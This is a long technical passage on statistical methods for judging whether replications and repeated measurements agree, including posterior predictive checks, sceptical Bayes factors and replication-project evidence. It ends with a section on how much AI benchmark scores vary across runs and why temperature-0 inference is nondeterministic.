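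Leave-one-out checks waste less data because they predict each observation from all the others. For the five runs, the p-values are 0.58, 0.26, 1.00, 0.58 and 0.025. But about one in eight sets of five runs would include a p-value as low as 0.025 even if nothing were wrong with the runs.

The five values also depend on one another, since the low score pulls down the predictions for the other four runs. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this dependence matters in finite datasets and that its strength depends on the model's complexity. Standard tests of uniformity assume that the values are independent, and so reject bad models too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that allow for the dependence. Refitting the model for every observation can be slow, but analysts can usually approximate the refits by reweighting a single fit.

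None of these methods works if the simulations omit a source of variation. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, simulated 500 datasets from a model with a hidden value behind each observation, and fitted the correct model to each. When they generated predictions from the hidden values inferred for old observations, the p-values were not uniform, even though the test data were new, because the predictions did not fully account for differences between samples. A check on a new laboratory can fail in the same way if the analyst simulates that laboratory's results with an old laboratory's true effect.

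### Whether calibration matters

Andrew Gelman, who helped to develop these checks, calls the crowding "a feature not a bug" in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Gelman (2007) argues in *Comment* that analysts already know their models are wrong, so they gain little from controlling how often a check rejects a true model. They should want to know how the data differ from the model. On this view, a p-value of 0.2 needs no calibration because it already means that, under the model, 20% of future datasets would be at least as extreme as this one.

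*Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013) gives a case where the crowding is harmless. A measurement of 500 has a standard error of 1, and the prior for the true value is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, while the recalibrated one is about 3 in 10 million because 500 is five prior standard deviations from zero. But the prior has almost no influence on the estimate, which is 499.95, so an analyst who cares about the estimate has nothing to fix.

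In Gelman's other example, the crowding can hide a poor fit. An analyst planned 1,000 measurements but has only 10, simulates the other 990 from the model, and checks whether the full set is skewed. Since 99% of the set came from the model, it will fit the model even if the 10 real measurements are badly skewed. Gelman therefore recommends avoiding test quantities that rely heavily on unknowns supplied by the model. This warning applies to Zhao and Wen's default quantity when there are few experiments, because two or three contain little information about the heterogeneity, φ.

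Gelman's position makes sense for someone improving a model, but it is less convincing for someone who must decide which of a hundred repeats to investigate. That person needs to know how many sound repeats the check will flag, so the p-value should be calibrated.

A calibrated p-value still doesn't measure how important a discrepancy is. Gelman describes an election model with a 95% predictive interval of 13.0% to 14.3% for the share of elections that switched parties. The actual share was 12.6%, so the model clearly failed the check, but an error of about one percentage point made no practical difference.

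### A p-value without an alternative

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, objects that a predictive p-value is inconclusive whether it is large or small, because the analyst hasn't specified what else might be true. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a curve, with occasional outliers, and fitted a straight line. The points visibly bend away from the line, but a test quantity based on the two end points and the two middle points gave a p-value of 0.116, so the wrong model passed. Kruschke then fitted the model that had actually produced the data and searched for a test quantity that would reject it. A contrived comparison of two stretches of the data did, with a p-value of 0.032.

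Kruschke recommends building the suspected fault into a larger model and estimating its size. When the model included a term for curvature, the estimate was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so the curve was unmistakable. We can do the same for the five benchmark runs by adding a term for a shift in the last run. With a flat prior, the estimated shift is −5 points, with a 95% interval from −9.4 to −0.6. Like the p-value of 0.025, this interval suggests that something changed, but it also shows that the change could be anything from trivial to very large.

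Gelman and Shalizi defend checking a model without specifying an alternative. Physicists knew from anomalies such as Mercury's orbit that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity to replace it. In practice Gelman and Shalizi's position is close to Kruschke's, since they also favour expanding a model that fails. Kruschke's worry about searching for a test quantity is less serious in replication, where the obvious quantity is the difference between the two estimates and the analyst can commit to it in advance. An evaluator who has flagged a result should still estimate how much it changed.

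### Methods that compare explicit alternatives

Several methods for judging replications specify the alternatives from the start. Most of them use a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

The replication Bayes factor, which Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed in 2014, compares how probable the repeat's result is if the effect is exactly zero with how probable it is under the posterior from the original study. In the earlier example, the original estimate was 0.5 and the repeat was 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.15. The repeat is about 6.7 times as probable if the effect is zero as it is under the original's posterior. The predictive check, with a p-value of 0.06, didn't flag this pair. The Bayes factor and the check are compatible, because 0.1 is slightly surprising if the original was right and unremarkable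 if there is no effect.

The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If the repeat found 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01, the Bayes factor would overwhelmingly favour the original, because 0.1 is ten standard errors from zero. The predictive check would flag the repeat as too far below 0.5, with a p-value of about 0.008. A large enough repeat can therefore count as a success under the Bayes factor however small its effect, which Pawel and Held (2021) call the shrinkage paradox in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*. Consonni and Egidi (2024), in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, treat the same behaviour as a virtue, which they call consistency, because with enough data the method always correctly determines whether the effect is zero. This behaviour is desirable if the original claim was that an effect exists,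 but not if the claim was about the effect's size.

Leonhard Held's sceptical p-value starts from a person who doubts the original finding. The sceptic's prior centres on zero and is just narrow enough that the sceptic's 95% interval for the effect still includes zero after the original data are taken into account. In the example, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.11. The analyst then applies Box's check to the repeat, using the sceptic's prior. A conflict supports the original finding, because it is evidence against the sceptic's view. The sceptical p-value is the strictest level at which the repeat conflicts with the sceptic's prior.

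The repeat would have to reach 0.36 to contradict the sceptic at the 0.05 level. The predictive check flags only repeats below 0.08 or above 0.92, so a repeat between 0.08 and 0.36, such as the actual result of 0.1, neither contradicts the original nor confirms it. Pawel and Held also describe a less strict, recalibrated version of the sceptical p-value, for which the repeat would have to reach about 0.26.

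Their own method, the sceptical Bayes factor, compares the sceptic's prior with that of an advocate who believes the original. The repeat succeeds if it favours the advocate by at least a chosen ratio, which also determines how sceptical the sceptic is. In their example, the original estimate is 3 standard errors from zero and an equally precise repeat is 2.5 from zero. These agree closely, with a predictive p-value of about 0.72. But if the chosen ratio is 10 to 1, the repeat fails because it favours the advocate by only 3.5 to 1. If the ratio is 3 to 1, the sceptic's prior is narrower, and the repeat succeeds because it favours the advocate by 7.4 to 1.

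The table compares the methods on the original example. The predictive check uses a flat prior and no heterogeneity.

| Method | What the analyst must specify | Result for 0.5, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive check | A model of reproducible results | p ≈ 0.06, no flag |
| Replication Bayes factor | Also an exact value for "no effect" | 6.7 to 1 in favour of no effect |
| Sceptical p-value | Also a "no effect" value and a sceptic's prior centred on it | No success at the 0.05 level |
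| Sceptical Bayes factor | Also a "no effect" value, a sceptic's prior and an advocate's prior | No success at any level |

The extra assumptions let these methods count evidence in favour of an effect, which a check can't do, but the assumptions can be poor. Consonni and Egidi point out that a sceptic's prior may be unrealistic given the original data. In the example, the original estimate is 2.7 standard deviations from what Held's sceptic would predict. Consonni and Egidi propose a sceptic who gives some probability to an effect of exactly zero and spreads the rest more widely.

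Comparing two hypotheses also shows only which one predicts better, and both may predict badly. Pawel and Held give a case in which the replication Bayes factor indicates success when the repeat's effect is in the opposite direction to the original's and more than 2.66 times as large. This happens because "no effect" predicts such a result even worse than the original does. A predictive check would flag that repeat.

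"No effect" often has no clear meaning for a benchmark score. A leading model obviously scores above zero, and the evaluator wants to know whether the score has changed. The methods in the table are better suited to claims that one model beats another, because a difference of zero is then a natural alternative.

### How little a pass can mean

Gelman and Shalizi point out that a high p-value supports a model only if the check would probably have failed a false one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property severity. We can calculate it for a repeat of the study that estimated an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.15. The table shows how often the repeat would pass if the true effect were zero, and if it were half the original estimate.

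| Standard error of the repeat | Chance of passing if the true effect is 0 | Chance of passing if the true effect is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Less than 0.1% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 29% | 87% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 91% |

If the reference model is true, the repeat passes 95% of the time. With a standard error of 0.30, it also passes 70% of the time when there is no effect, so a pass is only about 1.4 times as likely if the reference model is true. With a standard error of 0.05, a pass practically rules out an effect of zero.

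Even the most precise of these repeats usually passes when the true effect is half the original estimate. A perfectly precise repeat would estimate 0.25 and pass every time, since 0.25 is inside the range the noisy original allows. A pass therefore can't show that an effect has kept its size unless the original was precise too. An analyst can also make almost any repeat pass by tolerating enough heterogeneity.

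An evaluator who wants to claim that a result reproduced should report, alongside the p-value, the chance that the check would miss the smallest change that would matter. If the check would usually miss such a change, a pass means only that the evaluator didn't find a problem.

### Errors that every study shares

A wrong result can pass even a severe check, since two estimates can agree because both studies contain the same error. Alongi and colleagues raise this objection to comparing estimates and propose estimating the underlying effects instead.

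The analyst first chooses a threshold, ε (epsilon), and treats effects between −ε and ε as practically equivalent to zero. Effects outside that range are in the region of practical relevance. The analyst then fits a model that, like Zhao and Wen's, has an effect for each study and a shared effect. From the posterior, the analyst can calculate the probability that the shared effect is in the region of practical relevance, the probability that at least a chosen number of studies have effects of the same sign in that region, and the probability that both are true.

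Alongi and colleagues' two pairs of studies show why it helps to have several probabilities. The shared effect was about equally likely to exceed the threshold in both pairs. In the first pair, the individual studies' effects exceeded it with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.50, so the probability that both did is at most about 0.50. In the second pair, the probabilities were 0.88 and 0.83, so the joint probability is at least 0.71. Only the second pair therefore gives much assurance that both studies' effects exceeded the threshold.

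For the estimates of 0.5 and 0.1, with a flat prior and no heterogeneity, the probability that the shared effect exceeds 0.1 is about 0.97, and the probability that it exceeds 0.2 is about 0.83. These probabilities are more useful than a p-value of 0.06 to someone deciding whether to act on the result, if the thresholds are sensible.

However, the proposal doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Suppose two laboratories use the same faulty instrument, which adds 0.3 to every estimate, and the true effect is 0.2. Both will find about 0.5, and the posterior for the shared effect will also centre near 0.5. Each estimate is the sum of the true effect, the common error and some noise, and no analysis of these estimates alone can separate the true effect from the common error. Alongi and colleagues' model has no term for a common error, so it would give a high probability to an effect that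 is mostly an artefact.

Separating the two requires a study in which the error would differ. Alongi and colleagues use Machery's distinction between a replication, which draws new participants but keeps the treatment, measurements and setting the same, and an extension, which changes one of those things or samples from a different population. Only an extension that changes the instrument could expose the faulty instrument. Repeating a benchmark run with the same items, harness and grader changes even less than a replication does, so it can't expose a mistake in the answer key.

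## Evidence from simulations and from replication projects

Researchers can test a predictive check on simulated data or on real replications. In a simulation, they know which results are sound because they generated the data, so they can count how many of the unsound ones the check flags. In a real replication project, they can count the flags but don't know the true effects.

### Simulated batch effects

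Zhao and Wen first simulated batch effects, errors that arise when a laboratory processes samples in groups that differ for technical reasons. Each simulated experiment measured a quantity in 100 patients and 100 healthy people. The true difference between patients and healthy people was 0.5, and the noise in each person's measurement had a standard deviation of 1, so the estimated difference had a standard error of about 0.14.

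In the original experiment only, they also divided the 200 people into two batches and shifted one batch's measurements. Batch membership had a correlation of 0.7 with being a patient, so about 70% of the shift ended up in the estimate. They drew the shift at random from a bell curve centred on zero and raised the curve's standard deviation, η (eta), from 0 to 1. They simulated 5,000 pairs of experiments at each setting and flagged pairs with a p-value below 0.05.

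Without a batch effect, the p-values were close to uniform, as they should be. The check flagged more pairs as the batch effects grew. When Zhao and Wen made the repeats noisier, with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 per person, the p-values moved back towards uniform. The table gives approximate rates for this design, using the simpler check with a flat prior and no heterogeneity.

| Typical size of the batch shift (η) | Noise per person in the repeat | Share of pairs flagged |
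|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 59% |
| 1 | 5 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 8% |

Even with the largest batch effects and a precise repeat, the check misses about four in ten contaminated pairs, partly because many of the random shifts are small. When η is 1, about 16% of the shifts are smaller than 0.2 in absolute value, too small to move the original estimate by one standard error. With the noisiest repeats, the check flags contaminated pairs hardly more often than sound ones.

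Zhao and Wen also simulated sets of five experiments, two of them with batch effects, and applied their check for a whole set. This check also flagged more sets as the batch effects grew. The true effects differed slightly between experiments, within the range that the reference model tolerates. Cochran's Q assumes that the true effects are identical, so it produced too many small p-values even without batch effects. The Bayesian check did not, but it largely agreed with Cochran's test once Zhao and Wen set its tolerance for such differences to zero.

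### Simulated selection

The second group of simulations imitated publication bias. Each experiment compared how often an outcome occurred in two groups of 100 people, and the true odds in one group were two-thirds of those in the other. Zhao and Wen kept an original experiment only if its p-value was below a cutoff of 0.05 or 0.01, but kept every repeat.

If about half the people have the outcome, the true effect is −0.41 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.28. An original study needs an estimate of at least 0.55 in absolute value to reach a p-value of 0.05. Although no simulated laboratory made a mistake, almost every original that meets this threshold exaggerates the effect by more than a third, and the average exaggeration is about 80%.

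Zhao and Wen's default check was sensitive to this selection, but the one-sided check on the ratio of repeat to original was clearly more sensitive. Under the same simplifying assumptions as in the table above, the two-sided check flags about 8% of pairs when the cutoff is 0.05, and the one-sided check flags about 15%. With a cutoff of 0.01, the rates are about 15% and 26%. So even the one-sided check, which was designed for this problem, usually misses it in a single pair. It is more useful on a large collection of pairs, where an excess of small p-values becomes visible.

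The general check did worse on sets of ten experiments with 200 to 1,000 people each. Selection was gradual. At its strongest, an experiment with a p-value of 0.05 had an 89% chance of being kept, and one with a p-value of 0.5 had a 3% chance. The general check measures how widely the estimates spread, and under selection the spread was smaller than the reference model predicts. Selection removes the small studies that happened to find little or nothing, so the remaining estimates agree more closely, which would have reassured an analyst who ran only this check.

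The test quantity based on Egger regression, which measures whether noisier studies report larger effects, did detect the selection, more so as the selection grew stronger. It was slightly more sensitive than the classical Egger test. Zhao and Wen conclude that no single check is enough.

### The psychology project again

Zhao and Wen applied their checks to 73 pairs of studies from the *Reproducibility Project: Psychology*. A calibrated check would flag three or four pairs if all of them were sound, but the default check flagged 15. Patil, Peng and Leek had used a prediction interval that allows no heterogeneity on the same pairs, and it flagged 22. The one-sided check for inflated original results also flagged 22, including 13 of the default check's 15.

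The one-sided check puts its whole 5% on repeats whose effects are too small, so the two pairs that only the default check flagged must have had repeats with larger effects than predicted. The nine pairs that only the one-sided check flagged had repeats whose effects were too small, with default p-values between 0.05 and 0.10.

The drop from 22 flags to 15 is partly due to the tolerated heterogeneity, which widens the prediction interval. This matters most for precise studies. If both standard errors are 0.05, tolerating a φ of 0.1 widens the flat-prior interval from ±0.14 to ±0.31. If both are 0.30, it only widens from ±0.83 to ±0.88. The default check also reduces the number of flags by pulling the prediction towards zero, which makes small effects in the repeat less surprising.

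Most of the flagged repeats had estimates closer to zero than the originals. Zhao and Wen infer that publication bias could explain a large share of the irreproducible results. In *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment*, Hung and Fithian (2019) tested this more directly by building selection into the reference model.

They began with an idealised case in which every experiment has the same true effect, every repeat is exact, and only significant originals are published. If the true effect equals one standard error, fewer than 1% of the published originals have the wrong sign, but about 83% of the repeats fail to reach significance in the original direction. The psychology project's failure rate was 64%, so selection alone could have produced it.

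For the real data, Hung and Fithian treated each original estimate as a draw from a bell curve with the nonsignificant part cut off. Under this model, an original that only just reached significance is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because a small effect and good luck could easily have produced it. The prediction intervals are therefore wider, and fewer repeats fall outside them. Of the 46 pairs suited to the method, 18 (39%) were inconsistent before the adjustment and seven (15%) after it. Selection accounts for many of the inconsistencies, but seven is still about three times as many as chance would produce.

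Another way to deal with selection is to use a better prior. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, prove that if publication depends only on the p-value, selection doesn't change the chance that a published finding with a given p-value will replicate. Selection changes how many published findings have each p-value, but not the mix of true effects among findings with the same p-value. An analyst who knows how true effects are distributed across a field can therefore make good predictions without correcting for selection. Flat priors lack this information, and Zhao and Wen's default prior takes its scale from the original estimate, which selection may have inflated.

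Vu and Faridani estimated these distributions for experimental economics, psychology and social science, and predicted which replications would be significant. Their predictions were more accurate than those of prediction markets, in which people bet on the results. This is good evidence that predictive distributions can work on real replications when the prior is realistic.

The replication teams chose their sample sizes using the original estimates, which may also have lowered the project's success rate. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, argue that this introduced enough bias to explain why the project had a lower success rate than similar projects. For example, if an original estimate is twice the true effect, a repeat planned to have a 90% chance of reaching significance has only about a 37% chance. A predictive check handles this problem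 better than the significance rule because it accounts for the repeat's precision.

### The COVID-19 review

Zhao and Wen's other real example was a review of whether existing heart disease worsens the outcome of COVID-19. Six studies measured deaths and another six measured severe illness. All were observational, with 24 to 441 patients each. The table gives the p-values from the classical tests and from Zhao and Wen's checks.

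| Outcome | Spread: Cochran's Q | Spread: Bayesian check | Publication bias: Egger test | Publication bias: Bayesian check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.221 | 0.278 | 0.429 | 0.598 |
| Severe illness | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.240 |

The estimates from the studies of severe illness disagreed by more than the reference model allows. The Bayesian p-value was ten times the classical one because the model allows for some heterogeneity, but both methods flagged the set. Most of the disagreement came from one large study, Qin 2020, which found a smaller effect than the others. Without it, the Bayesian p-value rose to 0.157.

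Dropping the study that disagrees most will usually raise the p-value, whatever the reason for the disagreement, so a higher p-value without Qin 2020 does not show that Qin 2020 was wrong. The other five studies could be wrong instead, because Qin 2020 was one of the larger studies and publication bias inflates estimates from small studies more than those from large ones.

The two tests for publication bias give opposite results, and neither is reliable with six studies. The usual advice is to run the Egger test only on ten or more studies. Zhao and Wen saw no clear trend in the plotted estimates, but they warn that their p-value of 0.240 doesn't rule out publication bias.

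### A conflict that the p-values missed

A predictive p-value can also be high when two studies obviously conflict. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, analysed an experiment on "moral credentialing", the theory that people who have shown they are not prejudiced feel freer to act in a prejudiced way. The original study estimated an effect of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.06. They chose three laboratories with differing results from the twenty that repeated the experiment.

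Macrì-Demartino and colleagues gave each repeat a prior that mixes the original study's posterior with a very wide bell curve centred on zero. The original gets more weight if the repeat agrees with it, but if the two conflict, the weight moves to the wide curve and the original has little influence on the result. They fitted this model to each repeat, and to the three repeats pooled, and ran a posterior predictive check each time. The p-values were all between 0.466 and 0.606. Values near 0 or 1 would have suggested that the model fitted poorly, so they found no evidence against it.

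The last column of the table shows what happens when the original alone predicts each repeat, with a flat prior and no heterogeneity.

| Repeat | Estimate | Standard error | Predictive p-value from the original alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Montana State | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Ashland | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Three repeats pooled | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The Ashland repeat clearly contradicts the original. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues also found this in a different part of their analysis, where a Bayes factor favoured discarding the original by 9.9 to 1. Their predictive check didn't detect the conflict because it tests whether the mixture model can describe the repeat, and the model had already adapted to the repeat by discarding the original. The p-values between 0.466 and 0.606 are therefore no evidence that the studies agree.

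Pooling the three repeats also hides the conflict, because their average is consistent with the original. Cochran's test on the three gives a p-value of about 0.003, which indicates that they are inconsistent with one another.

### How much the verdict depends on the measure

A predictive interval is one of many ways to judge a replication. Alongi and colleagues cite a review by Heyard and colleagues that lists 50. Four common measures lead to different conclusions about the same pair of original and repeat studies. The table shows these measures for the original study that found 0.5, with a standard error of 0.15, paired with repeats that found 0.1 at two levels of precision.

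| Measure of success | Repeat's standard error 0.15 | Repeat's standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeat is significant in the same direction | Failure | Success |
| The repeat is inside the 95% prediction interval | Success | Failure |
| The original estimate is inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval | Failure | Failure |
| The pooled estimate is significant | Success | Success |

Measures of replication success disagree just as much in real projects. Reported success rates for the psychology project range from 36% to 68%, according to *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*. A project that repeated 18 economics experiments had rates from 61.1% to 83.3% on four measures. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* retested 274 claims, and thirteen measures gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

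Some of that last range could arise because not every measure suits every study. Only the significance rule could be applied to all 164 papers, and some measures covered just two-thirds of them. But the highest and lowest rates came from sets of 153 and 157 papers, so most of the gap between them must come from the measures themselves.

Pooling the original with the repeat and testing the combined effect for significance gave the highest rate, while measures that compare the sizes of the two effects tended to give low rates. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the repeats. Many repeats therefore found an effect in the same direction as the original but much smaller. Such a repeat can count as a success if the claim is that the effect exists, but as a failure if the claim is about its size.

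The measures also disagreed about which papers had replicated. The correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51. The highest was between the significance rule and the researchers' own judgement, so the researchers were probably applying that rule. The three measures based on confidence or prediction intervals correlated fairly well with one another (0.60 to 0.74) but only weakly with the rest.

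A better measure would help only to a limited extent, because the problem is mostly a lack of data. Van Aert and colleagues point out that the prediction interval is equivalent to Cochran's test when there is one original and one repeat. They also cite a proof that, if the model's assumptions hold, no other unbiased test of whether the two true effects are equal is more likely to detect a difference. They prefer to estimate the effect from both studies together, correcting for selection of the original. In their re-analysis of the 274-claim project, the combined estimates were much closer to the repeats than to the originals.

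### Whether a flagged study was wrong

None of these re-analyses can show how many of the flagged originals were wrong. If the default check's 15 flags in psychology include the three or four expected by chance, about 11 reflect a real discrepancy, but the check can't identify which 11 or which study in each pair is at fault. Hung and Fithian write that a real discrepancy could come from an error in either study, a difference in procedure that experts would have expected to matter, or a small difference in circumstances that nobody could have anticipated.

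Simulations avoid this difficulty, but their results apply only to the faults the researchers chose to simulate. Zhao and Wen simulated faults in the original and left the repeats free of them. Their sensitivity figures therefore don't cover a badly run repeat of a sound original, which would produce the same kind of flag.

Vu and Faridani calculated how much a single repeat should change our belief in a finding, using the significance rule as the measure of success. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of exactly 0.05, the probability that the true effect is close to zero is 0.16 before any repeat. A successful repeat of the same size lowers it to 0.02, while a failed one raises it only to 0.21. Failure changes the probability so little because even a faultless repeat of this kind has only about a one-in-four chance of success.

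## Repeated AI benchmark runs under fixed settings

To judge whether a second benchmark score is consistent with the first, an evaluator needs to know how much the score varies under fixed settings. Several groups have measured this variation by running the same system on the same benchmark many times.

### How far scores move

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and automated tests determine whether a model has fixed each one. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on it, each with two harnesses, at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

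Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the totals do. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software work, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run with the R2E-Gym harness. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on more than a third of the tasks.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found much larger swings on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require external tools. They ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, 23 times. It solved between 55 tasks (57.9%) and 73 tasks (76.8%) per run, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from the grading, because a language model writes new marking criteria for every task in every run and then grades against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not regrade a fixed set of answers,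 so their data can't separate the grader's noise from the model's.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and revise their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that rewards finishing levels in few actions. To measure the noise, they evaluated one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games. The average score was 48.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Scores on single games varied far more, with a standard deviation of 18.8 for the median game. The harness's original score, 53.6, was the second highest of the ten. All ten scores were well above the first version's 20.4, so noise can't explain that improvement. But a gain of four or five points would have been impossible to interpret from single runs.

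| Benchmark and system | Items | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent | 500 | 10 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 and 32.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym | 500 | 10 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 and 26.4 |
| LiveMCPBench, MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 23 | 69.4 | 5.4 | 57.9 and 76.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 10 | 48.5 | 4.0 | 43.4 and 55.4 |

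The standard deviations are easier to compare than the ranges, because a range grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, ten runs typically span about 3.1 standard deviations, and 23 runs span about 3.9.

Noise of this size can change rankings. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration 30 times, covering twelve models, ten reasoning strategies and six tasks. A reasoning strategy is a way of organising the model's work, such as having it explore several lines of thought before it answers. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so running each of the two once would give the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. The best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. If both strategies' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a 77% win rate means their averages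 are about one standard deviation apart.

Other benchmarks look more stable. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested eight models on 20 separately generated sets of logic puzzles about things with invented names, and found no significant differences between the sets. For five of the eight models, the standard deviation was below 4% of the average score on both types of puzzle. This is a harder test of stability than a repeated run because every set contains new items.

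However, 4% of an average score of 90% is 3.6 points, which is larger than any standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Sadhu and colleagues also report that about 95% of the variance in scores came from differences between models and puzzle types, not between sets. That percentage would be high even if the scores were fairly noisy, because some models scored about 50% on one type while others scored nearly 90%. For instance, standard deviations of 17 points between models and 4 points between sets would give 95%. DERELAB can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but its stability figures don't mean that it can separate two similar models.

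### Why temperature 0 does not give identical answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should make two runs on the same question identical, but rounding usually makes them differ.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model does a huge number of additions for each token, so a different order changes the probabilities slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is more probable.

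*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the many processors on a chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time, and generating text doesn't normally involve operations that depend on which processor finishes first.

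Results vary between runs with the same settings mainly because the server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To run efficiently, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the arithmetic for the same question changes slightly. Engineers can prevent this by writing software that always adds in the same order, but it may run more slowly.

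Even with a fixed random seed, the probabilities still shift with the rounding, so the same random number can pick a different token. Potatmitis and colleagues add that most commercial providers either offer no control over the seed or can't guarantee the same output after they change their infrastructure. Agents, which use tools over many steps, also vary for other reasons, such as how long a tool takes to respond.

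A tiny difference between runs can grow because the model reads its own earlier output. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". One went on to search a single file and the other a whole directory. The model failed in the first run because it put its new code in the wrong place, but solved the task in the second.

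Lowering the temperature only delays the point where two runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, both very early in a long task. After two runs diverge, they are practically separate attempts, whatever caused the first difference. This probably explains why temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness, and why Potatmitis and colleagues also found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs, but this could be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

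Temperature 0 can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% on nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation was 1.0 in both cases, so temperature 0 lowered the score without making it steadier.

### The variance of a score

A simple model separates run noise from item noise. Suppose that a system has a fixed probability pᵢ of solving item i, that its attempts are independent, and that the N items in the benchmark are a random sample from a large population of similar items. The evaluator runs the whole benchmark R times and averages the results. We need two quantities:

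- item variance, B: the variance of pᵢ across items
- within-item variance, W: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across items

The within-item variance measures how unpredictable a single attempt is. It is zero if the system always solves or always fails each item, and largest if the system has a 50% chance of solving every item.

The variance of the score then follows in three steps:

1. A single attempt at an item has within-item variance W on average. Averaging R independent attempts reduces this to W/R.
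2. A randomly chosen item also has its own level of difficulty, which adds B. This term doesn't shrink with R, because repeating an item doesn't change how hard it is.
3. Averaging over N independently chosen items divides the total by N.

Therefore

Var(score) = (B + W/R) / N

For a single run, this is the textbook binomial formula. If μ is the average of pᵢ, then W equals μ minus the average of pᵢ², and B equals the average of pᵢ² minus μ². Their sum is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). The binomial standard error therefore gives the right total for one run, but doesn't show how much of that total is run noise.

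If the evaluator only wants to know how the system performs on these particular items, B plays no part, and the variance is W/(NR).

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the single-run variance that comes from the items:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is also the correlation between the results of two runs on the same item. It is 1 when a system solves the same items every time, so a second run adds no information, and 0 when the system has the same chance of success on every item, so repeating an old item is as informative as trying a new one. The 95% figure for DERELAB is also an intraclass correlation, but it groups results by model and puzzle type instead of by item, so it can't be used in this formula.

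The ICC also shows what goes wrong when an evaluator pools the runs. Five runs of a 100-item benchmark produce 500 results, and it is tempting to put 500 into the binomial formula. But five results on the same item are partly copies of one another. For performance on new items, the true variance is larger than the pooled one by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ICC

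For performance on the fixed set of items, the true variance is the pooled variance multiplied by 1 − ICC. Unless the ICC is zero, the pooled interval is therefore too wide for performance on those items and too narrow for performance on new ones.

### What repetition can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these quantities for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 attempts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. They used LeetCode's own tests to check whether each program was correct. The results below are for the more detailed prompt, and the medians and ranges leave out two models whose settings were inconsistent.

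The models were quite consistent from run to run. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. The median ICC was 0.74, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95.

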